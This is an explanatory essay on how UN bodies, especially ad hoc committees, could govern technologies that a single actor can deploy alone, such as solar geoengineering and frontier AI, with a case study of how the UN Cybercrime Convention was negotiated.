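# Ad hoc UN committees and other UN bodies as venues for governing technologies that one actor can deploy alone

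## Which technologies can one actor deploy alone, and what can the UN do about them?

A unilateral technology is one that a single actor can deploy without the consent of others and that affects people who had no say in the decision. Solar geoengineering, the release of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, is the standard example. Deep-seabed mining, reproductive cloning and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) share some or all of its features. States have brought all four to the United Nations (UN), working through the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, through the fifteen-member Security Council, and through ad hoc committees. These committees are temporary bodies that the Assembly creates for one task, often to draft a treaty.

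A technology is unilateral if one actor can afford it, deploying it does not physically require anyone else's consent, and its effects cross borders. A technology can meet these conditions even where the law forbids its deployment. A capable actor is a state, company or group with the means to deploy such a technology. A private capable actor's host state is the state with legal authority over it.

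### How four technologies meet the conditions

The four technologies differ sharply in cost. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) cites a 2012 estimate that solar geoengineering would cost around eight billion dollars a year, with a fleet of modified high-altitude aircraft as the leading method. He concludes that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody opposed it. Seabed mining needs a ship, a collecting vehicle and a pipe several kilometres long, which a well-funded company can buy. Reproductive cloning would need little more than a fertility laboratory, egg donors and surrogate mothers, though nobody has shown that the technique works safely in humans. Training and running frontier AI models takes data centres worth billions of dollars, so the technology is held by a few companies under the jurisdiction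 of a few states, chiefly the United States and China.

In practice, an actor can deploy any of the four technologies without other governments' agreement. A state can fly aircraft from its own airfields, a mining ship can work in waters outside any national jurisdiction, and a clinic can operate in private. An AI company can release a model over the internet, but it first needs advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through several countries. Governments along that chain can slow the company down before it builds a model, but they have much less influence over it afterwards. The law may still require consent. Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, have agreed that mining the international seabed requires a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

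Geoengineering has the widest physical reach. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5 °C over the next year or two, and a deliberate release would work in the same way. Seabed mining destroys habitat and stirs up sediment in an area that belongs to no single state, so the loss falls on everyone with a claim to it. Cloning fits this pattern least, because the medical risks fall on the child and the surrogate mother, and it is mainly patients, clinics and moral objections that cross borders. The effects of frontier AI spread through networks, because people in any country may use a model or suffer an attack carried out with it. The case for treating AI as a unilateral technology depends heavily on how large those effects could become, and experts disagree about that.

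### The free-driver problem

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to others. By contrast, solar geoengineering is so cheap that whoever wants the most of it can set the level for the whole world. Weitzman calls this the free-driver problem.

In his model, each nation *i* prefers some level of cooling *x*ᵢ, and producing it costs nothing. If nations act independently and nobody can easily undo the cooling, the outcome is the highest *x*ᵢ, so every nation that prefers less gets too much.

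Weitzman then looks for a voting rule that would do better. He assumes that each unit of cooling above a nation's preferred level causes its citizens a loss of λ, and each unit below causes a loss of 1 − λ. He sets λ above one half because he considers too much geoengineering more dangerous than too little. Under these assumptions, he proves that voting settles on the level with the smallest total loss if raising the level requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires 1 − λ. He suggests λ = 3/4, in a permanent body resembling a legislature, with votes in proportion to population.

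If five nations of equal population prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, the world gets 10 units when there is no rule. Under the three-quarters rule it gets 1 unit, because four of the five nations (80%) would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three (60%) would vote to go from 1 to 2. The five nations' losses total 3.75 at 1 unit and 25.5 at 10 units.

The proof requires every nation to have the same λ, which Weitzman admits is a very strong assumption. He also concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents. The General Assembly broadly resembles the voting body he proposes, but its votes on such questions do not bind states, and each member has one vote regardless of population.

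### The unilateralist's curse

A free driver serves its own interest, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that capable actors can also do harm when all of them want what is best for the world. In one of its illustrations, twenty nations can each release cooling aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and cools the planet. Each nation judges in good faith but with some error, and the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for all of them.

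If a technology is in truth harmful, and each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one deploys it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten actors could deploy an unsafe technology and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one deploys. With twenty actors, the chance that at least one deploys rises to 64%. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 5%, each actor would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

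The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for any of the four technologies. The 40% also depends on the assumption that the actors err independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistake, the risk for the group would be 5%, so partly shared errors would put it between 5% and 40%. For AI companies that read the same research and run similar tests, the risk is probably below 40%. But they decide again with each new model, and each decision adds another chance of error.

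Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Actors can pool their evidence before deciding. They can also lower their own estimates of the value of acting, as a careful bidder at an auction bids below his estimate because the winner has usually overestimated. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations of their errors, and each of four only if it is above 1. Alternatively, actors can keep their opinions and defer to a group decision, for example by following existing law.

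National law is not enough, because the country with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to permit it. If three host states decided instead of ten AI companies, each with the same 5% chance of error, the risk of at least one error would still be 14%, down from 40%. Where no suitable institution exists, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the actors able to deploy. They leave open whether the people affected should vote as well. For governments, this is partly a choice of venue, meaning the body in which states assess, negotiate or decide on a technology. A vote among capable actors needs only a small group, while a vote among everyone affected looks more like the General Assembly.

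The same arithmetic counts against rules that let one participant block a decision. Bostrom and colleagues use the Security Council veto as their example. If each of the five veto holders had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good measure, the Council would lose 23% of good measures. Consensus, the adoption of a text without a vote because no state formally objects, is even easier to block by mistake. If each of the UN's 193 members had only a 1% chance of mistakenly objecting, at least one would object 86% of the time. Some vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest error, as Bostrom and colleagues accept, but the measure is blocked in either case.

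Some critics think the worry is overdone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour the principle of conformity, since dissidents and inventors who acted alone often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past only because it offset excessive deference to authority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects more narrowly that agents who allow for their own fallibility can escape much of the curse. Both points are fair for leaks and scientific ideas. They carry less weight for a deployment that nobody can reverse, and a government facing famine may not be willing to discount its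 own estimate.

A venue would have to treat the two problems differently. A body that only assesses a technology can help with the unilateralist's curse, because better shared evidence reduces honest error. A report is unlikely to stop a free driver, which already knows what it wants.

### Powers under the UN Charter

Under the United Nations Charter, the power to discuss and the power to compel belong to different organs. The General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations (Article 10), including on the principles that govern disarmament (Article 11). It starts studies to encourage the development of international law (Article 13) and may create subsidiary bodies (Article 22). It may also recommend measures for any situation likely to impair the general welfare, "regardless of origin" (Article 14), wording broad enough to cover geoengineering or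 AI. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, while most other questions need a simple majority.

None of these powers lets the Assembly order a state to stop. Its recommendations are non-binding, and only the Security Council can take coercive action, according to the *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) from the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR). Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer questions that need "action" to the Council, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice interpreted "action" as coercive or enforcement action. The Court added that the Assembly can do more than urge states to act, since it can set up commissions and other bodies with the consent of the states concerned. On that reading, the Assembly could create a body to monitor geoengineering, but the body could not inspect a state without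 its consent.

Article 12 also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it. But the two organs now often work on the same matter at the same time, and the Court accepted this practice in 2004. If a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, though it gains no new powers.

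The Security Council can bind every UN member, because all have agreed to carry out its decisions (Article 25 of the UN Charter). To use its powers under Chapter VII, it must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41). A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States (Article 27). The Council can therefore impose a rule on a state that never agreed to it, unless that state is one of these five or one of them protects it with a veto.

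A treaty can contain much more detailed duties than a recommendation, but it binds only the states that consent to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. If 150 states ratified a ban on solar geoengineering, the treaty itself would place no duty on a state that had not joined. A treaty normally applies to companies only through the law of the host state.

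### Types of UN body

States that want to take up a technology at the UN can choose among several types of body.

| Body | Who takes part | How long it lasts | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Committee | All UN members | Permanent | Draft resolutions for the Assembly |
| Ad hoc committee | Usually all members | Until its task or mandate ends | Often a draft treaty |
| Expert group | Usually a small number of experts | A few sessions | A report with recommendations |
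| Open-ended working group | All members | A fixed mandate | A report, sometimes with a proposal to negotiate |
| Diplomatic conference | States that accept the invitation | One negotiation | A treaty ready for signature |

The six Main Committees divide the Assembly's regular agenda by subject. A 2017 handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists disarmament under the First Committee, economic questions under the Second and legal questions under the Sixth, so a technology with military, commercial and legal sides does not clearly belong to any one of them. An ad hoc committee avoids this problem because the Assembly writes its mandate for a single subject. Under Rule 161 of the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, an ad hoc committee follows the rules of the Main Committees unless it or the Assembly decides otherwise. It sends its results to the full Assembly as recommendations.

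The United Nations' *Article 22*, a study of Assembly practice in the 2000s, describes six new ad hoc committees. Four led to a treaty or protocol, including the conventions against corruption and on the rights of persons with disabilities. The other two produced a review of a development programme for Africa and recommendations on crimes by UN staff. A mandate to draft a treaty does not guarantee that one will result. An older committee, which the Assembly set up in December 1996, helped to draft a convention on nuclear terrorism, but in 2009 the Assembly was still renewing the committee's mandate to write a comprehensive convention on terrorism.

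Expert groups are smaller than bodies open to all member states. On cybersecurity, a limited number of experts first met in a personal capacity, followed by open-ended working groups for all member states, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. The last of these working groups finished in July 2025. "Open-ended" refers to membership, not duration. Observer states, intergovernmental organisations and accredited non-governmental organisations may also attend the public meetings, according to Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*.

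UN bodies with similar names can have different membership rules. For a recent expert group on weapons in outer space, the Assembly required a fair geographical balance among the member states and told the group to work by consensus over two two-week sessions, according to a text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes every party to that convention, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

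A diplomatic conference is a meeting at which states negotiate and adopt a treaty, often after other bodies have done preparatory work. Peace and Health Blog's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2026) describes one example. An open-ended working group made its recommendation in 2016, and the Assembly acted on it on 23 December with resolution 71/258, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions. In 2017, states negotiated a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and adopted it on 7 July. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 and now has 75 ratifications, none of them from a state that possesses nuclear weapons.

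## How can a venue be judged on legitimacy and enforcement?

It is better to judge a venue on several criteria separately, because one overall grade can hide differences between them. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, for example, has the support of many states but does little to restrain the states that possess such weapons, since none of them has ratified it.

Some of these criteria concern legitimacy, meaning a venue's standing to make rules that states have reason to accept. Others concern verification and enforcement once a rule exists. Verification means checking whether the parties do what they agreed to. Enforcement means making actors comply, for example through sanctions, the loss of benefits, or national laws that a treaty requires.

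| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Can the body take up the technology without amending its founding text? |
| Inclusion of affected states | Can every state that the technology could harm speak and vote? |
| Participation of capable actors | What share of the actors able to deploy are members, or have a host state that is? |
| Fair procedure | Do all members see the drafts, have time to respond and receive public reasons for the outcome? |
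| Technical expertise | Can the body obtain a scientific assessment that governments cannot rewrite? |
| Power to bind | Does a decision bind a state that voted against it? |
| Verification | Would someone other than the deploying actor detect a violation in time to respond? |
| Enforcement | Would breaking the rule cost an actor more than it gains? |
| Speed of decision and revision | How long does it take to adopt a rule, and then to change it? |

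The General Assembly is strong on inclusion but weak on the power to bind states, while the Security Council is the reverse. How much each criterion matters also depends on the technology. Slow revision of rules is a bigger problem for frontier AI, where companies release new models every few months, than for a seabed mine that takes years to plan.

### What makes a venue legitimate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Their essay is about the normative sense. On their account, people subject to a legitimate institution have moral reasons to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule. A state that wanted more cooling than a legitimate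 venue allowed would therefore have some reason to accept the limit.

They reject three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. Requiring every state to consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies." The consent of democracies is better but insufficient. A weak democracy may join an institution such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) only because staying out would be too damaging. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters and may ignore the foreigners whom their decisions affect, which is the problem with a technology that one actor can deploy alone. Finally, a worldwide democracy is not feasible, because there is no global public or set of institutions to support one.

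Buchanan and Keohane propose a "Complex Standard" instead. It starts from a strong presumption that a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. To this they add three substantive conditions:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
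- Institutional integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. One that fails a condition may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. The example given for integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damning charge was that UN oversight bodies had not followed the prescribed accountability procedures.

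Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so the standard also requires it to release the information that critics need. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car. Outside groups must also be able to challenge the institution's goals and the terms on which it is held accountable. Delegates may take more aggressive negotiating positions in front of an audience. Buchanan and Keohane accept this drawback but still want a strong presumption in favour of openness.

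One gap in the standard is that it gives no special place to the states that can deploy unilateral technologies. A venue could have the consent of every democracy and still leave out China, one of the two main host states for frontier AI. The table therefore lists participation of capable actors as a separate criterion.

Political scientists also distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part and how they decide, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. In *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), Bodansky expected legitimacy to become a central issue in environmental law as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies. Bodansky's later handbook chapter, *Legitimacy*, discusses democracy, participation and transparency as bases of input legitimacy, and expertise and effectiveness as bases of output legitimacy. The two kinds can conflict.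 If the Security Council stopped a dangerous deployment within a week, it would gain output legitimacy, but most of the affected states would have had no vote.

### Whether compliance needs penalties

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states usually keep their agreements and that penalties are a minor reason why. They thought noncompliance usually resulted from an ambiguous treaty, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond the state's control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They distrusted sanctions, which work mainly against weak countries and can be imposed unilaterally only by major powers.

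In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this may be because states choose treaties they can keep without much effort. They therefore look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper agreements need larger penalties.

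A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose cheating brings a state a one-time gain *g*, after which the other parties withdraw benefits worth *b* per period for *T* periods. The state values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues use δ = 0.95. At that value, two periods of punishment deter cheating that gains a country up to about 1.85*b*, and permanent punishment deters cheating that gains it up to 19*b*. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to hold. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the agreement.

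The history of oil pollution at sea supports them. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but actual discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. After 1978, a new convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The case also supports Chayes and Chayes on transparency, since an inspector can check a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

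The evidence from arms control is more mixed. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had no strong penalties, but it also allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Later agreements required much more, also without enforcement provisions. One eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues discount these successes because the Soviet political system was collapsing, which is reasonable but makes their theory harder to refute. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more to increase cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

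Whether a venue needs penalties probably depends on what it requires of capable actors. Help and transparency may be enough for a duty to share safety tests or give notice of an experiment. The case for penalties is much stronger for a deep commitment, such as a rule that makes a state give up a technology it badly wants. The technology also affects when penalties can work. Solar geoengineering needs repeated releases, so sanctions could still persuade a state to stop after it had started. Once a company has published an AI model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so a penalty works only if the company fears it beforehand.

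### How well treaties work in practice

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases for evidence from many fields and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

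York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022) reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier suggested there that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

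The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research* (2022) reports that only enforcement, which here includes financial sanctions and expulsion, was associated with greater effectiveness. This finding favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who put much of their trust in transparency.

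The finding is a correlation, however, and states do not attach penalties to treaties at random. They may accept penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or they may insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would make it look less effective. The sample is also a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and it contains only treaties whose effects somebody has tried to measure.

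The results are also hard to apply to unilateral technologies. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists economic growth, health and trade flows as examples of outcomes. These change from year to year, so researchers can compare countries inside and outside a treaty. A treaty meant to prevent a single disastrous deployment may leave researchers nothing to count, even when it works. The study gives good reason to doubt a venue with no means of enforcement, but it cannot show how much enforcement would be enough.

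### A worked example from solar geoengineering

In *Solar Climate Intervention*, Biniaz and Bodansky (2020) assess existing venues for one technology, solar geoengineering. They imagine a group of countries that fears dangerous climate change and wants to decide together, with scientific advice, whether to use it. The countries might be planning far ahead, responding to an emergency such as the start of an ice-sheet collapse, or trying to protect one region, such as the Great Barrier Reef. Biniaz and Bodansky assume that enough research already exists, and ask where countries could assess it and where they could decide.

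For both jobs, a venue would have to consider two kinds of safety: whether the technology could help keep the climate safe, and whether the technology is itself safe. It would also have to consider whether deployment was practical. A venue for assessment should have:

- a mandate that covers these questions
- the expertise, membership and reputation to make policymakers listen
- the capacity to update its findings
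- enough protection from politics to stay objective

A venue for decisions also needs a suitable mandate and the authority to take the kind of decision required, and it must use science objectively. Biniaz and Bodansky add that a record of settling hard controversies would count in its favour.

| Forum | Possible job | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assessment | Rigorous and influential, but members may disagree on the scope of a report |
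| World Meteorological Organization | Assessment | Strong on the science, less suited to other questions |
| InterAcademy Partnership of national science academies | Assessment | Less political than the IPCC, but less influential |
| Intergovernmental biodiversity platform (IPBES) | Assessment | Covers effects on biodiversity only |
| UN marine experts (GESAMP) and UNESCO's oceanographic commission | Assessment | Cover effects on the sea only |
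| Regional science bodies | Assessment | Cover local effects |
| Security Council | Decision | Fast and able to bind all states, but small and subject to vetoes |
| General Assembly | Decision | Includes all UN members and has no veto, but cannot bind |
| G7 and G20 | Decision | Could build agreement among large economies, but cannot bind others |
| Stockholm anniversary conference of 2022 and its successors | Decision | Broad subject matter, but 2022 was probably too soon |
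| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Decision | Has no general decision-making body |
| Regional forums, such as the Pacific Islands Forum | Decision | Suited to regional projects whose effects stay in the region |
| UN Environment Programme and its Assembly | Both | Broad mandate, but decisions do not bind |
| UN climate treaties | Both | Right subject, but highly political and run by consensus |
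| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Both | Excellent scientific record, but its scope is too narrow |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Both | Narrow scope, and the United States is not a party |
| London Convention and Protocol on ocean dumping | Both | Limited to the marine environment |
| Arctic Council | Both | Good assessments, but only eight states, which decide by consensus |

Biniaz and Bodansky conclude that several forums could produce the assessment and that the IPCC is especially well placed to do so. Governments review and accept its reports, which gives the findings political weight, and its procedures protect the science from interference. The Security Council "may be uniquely placed" to make the decision, because it can act quickly and is the only forum that can bind every state. Its drawbacks are the veto and its small membership, which other states might object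 to. As of 2020, no global forum could handle both the assessment and the decision well.

A venue's good conduct on one subject is weak evidence of how it will handle a harder one. The Montreal Protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty, and its meetings are known for practical, science-based debate. But the meetings became more political when members discussed gases that mattered mainly for climate change.

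Biniaz and Bodansky's scenario suits the assessment of geoengineering better than it suits the problem of a lone actor. They set aside the "rogue state" and study countries that already want to decide together, so their desired features for a decision-making forum include authority but not verification or enforcement. A venue that had to restrain a free driver would need all three.

### Ten actors and two venues

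It may be hard to find a venue that is both strict and inclusive. Downs and colleagues suggest that a group can set and enforce deeper commitments if it admits only states that will rarely need to break them. They say they do not know whether states must sometimes choose between a strict agreement and a wide membership. If they must, a strict agreement could leave out states that are able to deploy the technology alone. In the ten-actor example of the unilateralist's curse, a 5% chance of error for each actor led to a risk of about 40% that at least one would deploy.

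Suppose a strict venue completely prevents eight of the actors from deploying but leaves out the other two. The remaining risk is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

An inclusive venue has all ten as members but no power to stop them. It shares evidence and advice, which halves each actor's chance of error to 2.5%. The risk is then

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22.4%

The strict venue does clearly better on these numbers, but they depend on the assumptions that the technology really is harmful, the actors' errors are independent, the strict venue's rules never fail, and the two outsiders are no more reckless than the rest. Changing a single assumption can reverse the ranking.

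| Assumption | Risk with the strict venue | Risk with the inclusive venue |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.75% | 22.4% |
| The inclusive venue cuts each error rate to 1% | 9.75% | 9.6% |
| The strict venue leaves out five actors | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| The strict venue leaves its eight members with a 2% error rate each | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| The two outsiders start with a 20% error rate each | 36.0% | 33.9% |

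For small error rates, the combined risk is close to the sum of the individual rates. The strict venue leaves two actors at 5% each, or 10% in total. To match that, the inclusive venue has to reduce the error rate of its ten members to about 1% each. Sharing evidence would have to remove roughly four-fifths of their errors, which is a lot to expect of a body that can only advise.

The outsiders' recklessness is perhaps the most realistic reason for a reversal. The states most eager to deploy have the most to lose by joining a treaty, so they are more likely to stay out. In the example, the inclusive venue becomes the better choice once each outsider's initial error rate exceeds about 17.6%, provided the venue can still halve that rate. An outsider that ignored the inclusive venue's advice would be just as dangerous under either venue.

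The calculation leaves out the benefits lost by blocking a good technology, which could be large if the strict venue is too cautious. It also covers only honest mistakes. The inclusive venue does not restrain a free driver, and the strict venue does so only if the free driver is among the eight.

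## How does an ad hoc committee produce a treaty, and what happens when powerful states object?

The UN Convention against Cybercrime took five years to go from a divided General Assembly vote to an agreed text. Two years later, it is still not in force. It has passed through every stage in the table below except the last.

| Stage | What happens | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's draft | A state or group submits a draft resolution to a Main Committee | No single state, though a majority can vote to end the debate |
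| Main Committee vote | All UN members vote on the draft and any amendments | Half of those voting yes or no |
| Budget | The Secretary-General estimates the cost and the Fifth Committee reviews it | More than a third of those voting in the Assembly |
| Assembly resolution | The Assembly creates the committee and gives it a task | Half of those voting, or more than a third on "important questions" |
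| Bureau and modalities | States elect officers and settle who attends and how the committee decides | Usually half of those voting |
| Negotiating sessions | States work through a text that the chair prepares | One state under strict consensus, otherwise a third or half |
| Adoption | The committee approves the treaty and sends it to the Assembly | The same share in the committee, then usually half in the Assembly |
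| Signature and ratification | Each government signs, then completes its national procedure | Each state, but only for itself |
| Entry into force | The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified | Any state whose ratification the treaty specifically requires |

Modalities are a negotiating body's rules, including who attends and how it decides. The bureau is the officers who run the committee: a chair, vice-chairs from the UN's regional groups, and a rapporteur, who prepares the reports.

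### A treaty that began with 79 votes

Russia sponsored the cybercrime resolution in 2019, with China's backing. An earlier treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, already covered much of the subject, but it came from the Council of Europe and Russia never joined it. The draft resolution went through the Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions.

The United States and the European Union (EU) opposed the resolution. Their delegates argued that a UN expert group was already studying whether a new treaty was needed, according to the Associated Press' *UN gives green light to draft treaty to combat cybercrime* (2019). The US delegate added that states did not agree on the need for a treaty and that the resolution would undermine existing cooperation.

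On 27 December 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 74/247, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2020), by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions and 21 members not voting. Abstentions do not count towards the result, so 41% of the UN's members were enough to start negotiations on a global treaty. The resolution received 57% of the yes and no votes, so it would have failed if the Assembly had required a two-thirds majority.

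The pandemic then delayed the committee's first meeting from August 2020 to May 2021. Russia and the United States drafted modalities together, but Russia took the draft to the Assembly while other states still expected consultations, and the United States objected. Two disputes followed, which the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* describes in detail.

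One was about voting. Russia's draft called for consensus but fell back on the Assembly's ordinary rules, under which a simple majority can decide. Russia's delegate said this meant that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus." Brazil proposed requiring a two-thirds majority instead, and allowing a vote only after the chair, acting on a decision of the bureau, had told the committee that every effort at consensus had failed. The EU and the United States supported Brazil, while China, Cuba and Syria spoke against the change. The amendment passed 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions.

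The other dispute was over a provision in the draft that let a single government veto the attendance of a particular non-governmental organisation. The United Kingdom proposed returning the decision on attendance to the committee's members, and its amendment passed by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the amended resolution without a vote.

### What a two-thirds rule changes

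If all 193 UN members vote, the three common rules allow very different minorities to stop a text.

| Rule | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 129 | 65 |
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 |

The Western states had lost the 2019 vote with 60 states on their side. They could not count on half the membership, but they could hope to get a third. A two-thirds rule therefore gave them a reason to stay and bargain, and gave the sponsors a reason to make concessions. Strict consensus would have protected the Western states even better, but it would have given Russia the same protection.

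Most UN committees try for consensus whatever the formal voting rule is. The rule still matters, because delegates know roughly how a vote would go if talks broke down. A state whose objection would attract only ten other votes has little bargaining power under either rule.

The chair also has considerable influence. Nearly 200 governments cannot draft a treaty together sentence by sentence, so they negotiate over a text that the chair has compiled from their proposals. A state that wants to change that text has to find support for an amendment, which is harder than defending existing wording.

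### From the first session to an agreed text

The 2021 resolution planned at least six sessions of ten days each, with a finished draft for the Assembly session that began in September 2023. The committee missed that date. Chaired by Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, it held six sessions in New York and Vienna between February 2022 and September 2023, then failed to agree at what was meant to be its last session in early 2024. It finished on 8 August 2024, after two more weeks of talks.

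In the final days of negotiations, Iran asked the committee to delete a paragraph stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. The committee rejected the deletion by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under strict consensus, Iran could have blocked any text that contained the paragraph, but the voting rule let the majority keep it. After losing this and several similar votes, the objectors let the whole treaty pass by consensus.

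The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024 (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024). None of the 60 states that had opposed the negotiation in 2019 asked for a vote on its result.

### The human rights dispute

The convention requires parties to criminalize acts such as ransomware attacks, online fraud, and the non-consensual sharing of intimate images. It also sets up a system for collecting electronic evidence and sharing it across borders. The evidence system has caused more alarm because it covers any "serious crime," which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If a government made criticism of its leader punishable by five years in prison, it could ask other parties for a critic's emails under the treaty.

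Rights groups warned of the danger to online freedom before the negotiation began (Paganini, 2019, *UN approves Russia-Cina sponsored resolution on new cybercrime convention*). Critics also object that the safeguards on surveillance depend largely on each country's own law. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, say the treaty will directly affect privacy, freedom of expression and due process because it will influence domestic criminal law and police powers.

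Negotiators reply that they put protections into the text. In addition to the paragraph that Iran tried to delete, the convention lets a state refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Viet Nam, which hosted the signing, describes the treaty as balancing security, human rights, privacy and national sovereignty, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Supporters also stress the benefits for poorer countries. At the signing, Secretary-General António Guterres called the treaty a vow that no country would be left defenceless, whatever its level of development, as CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* reports.

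The right to refuse helps a dissident whose data is held in a country with independent courts, but not one whose data is held by a government willing to cooperate. Two willing governments can already exchange evidence without a treaty, so the convention adds the most risk when a request goes to a country with weak courts and a government that has no strong view of the case.

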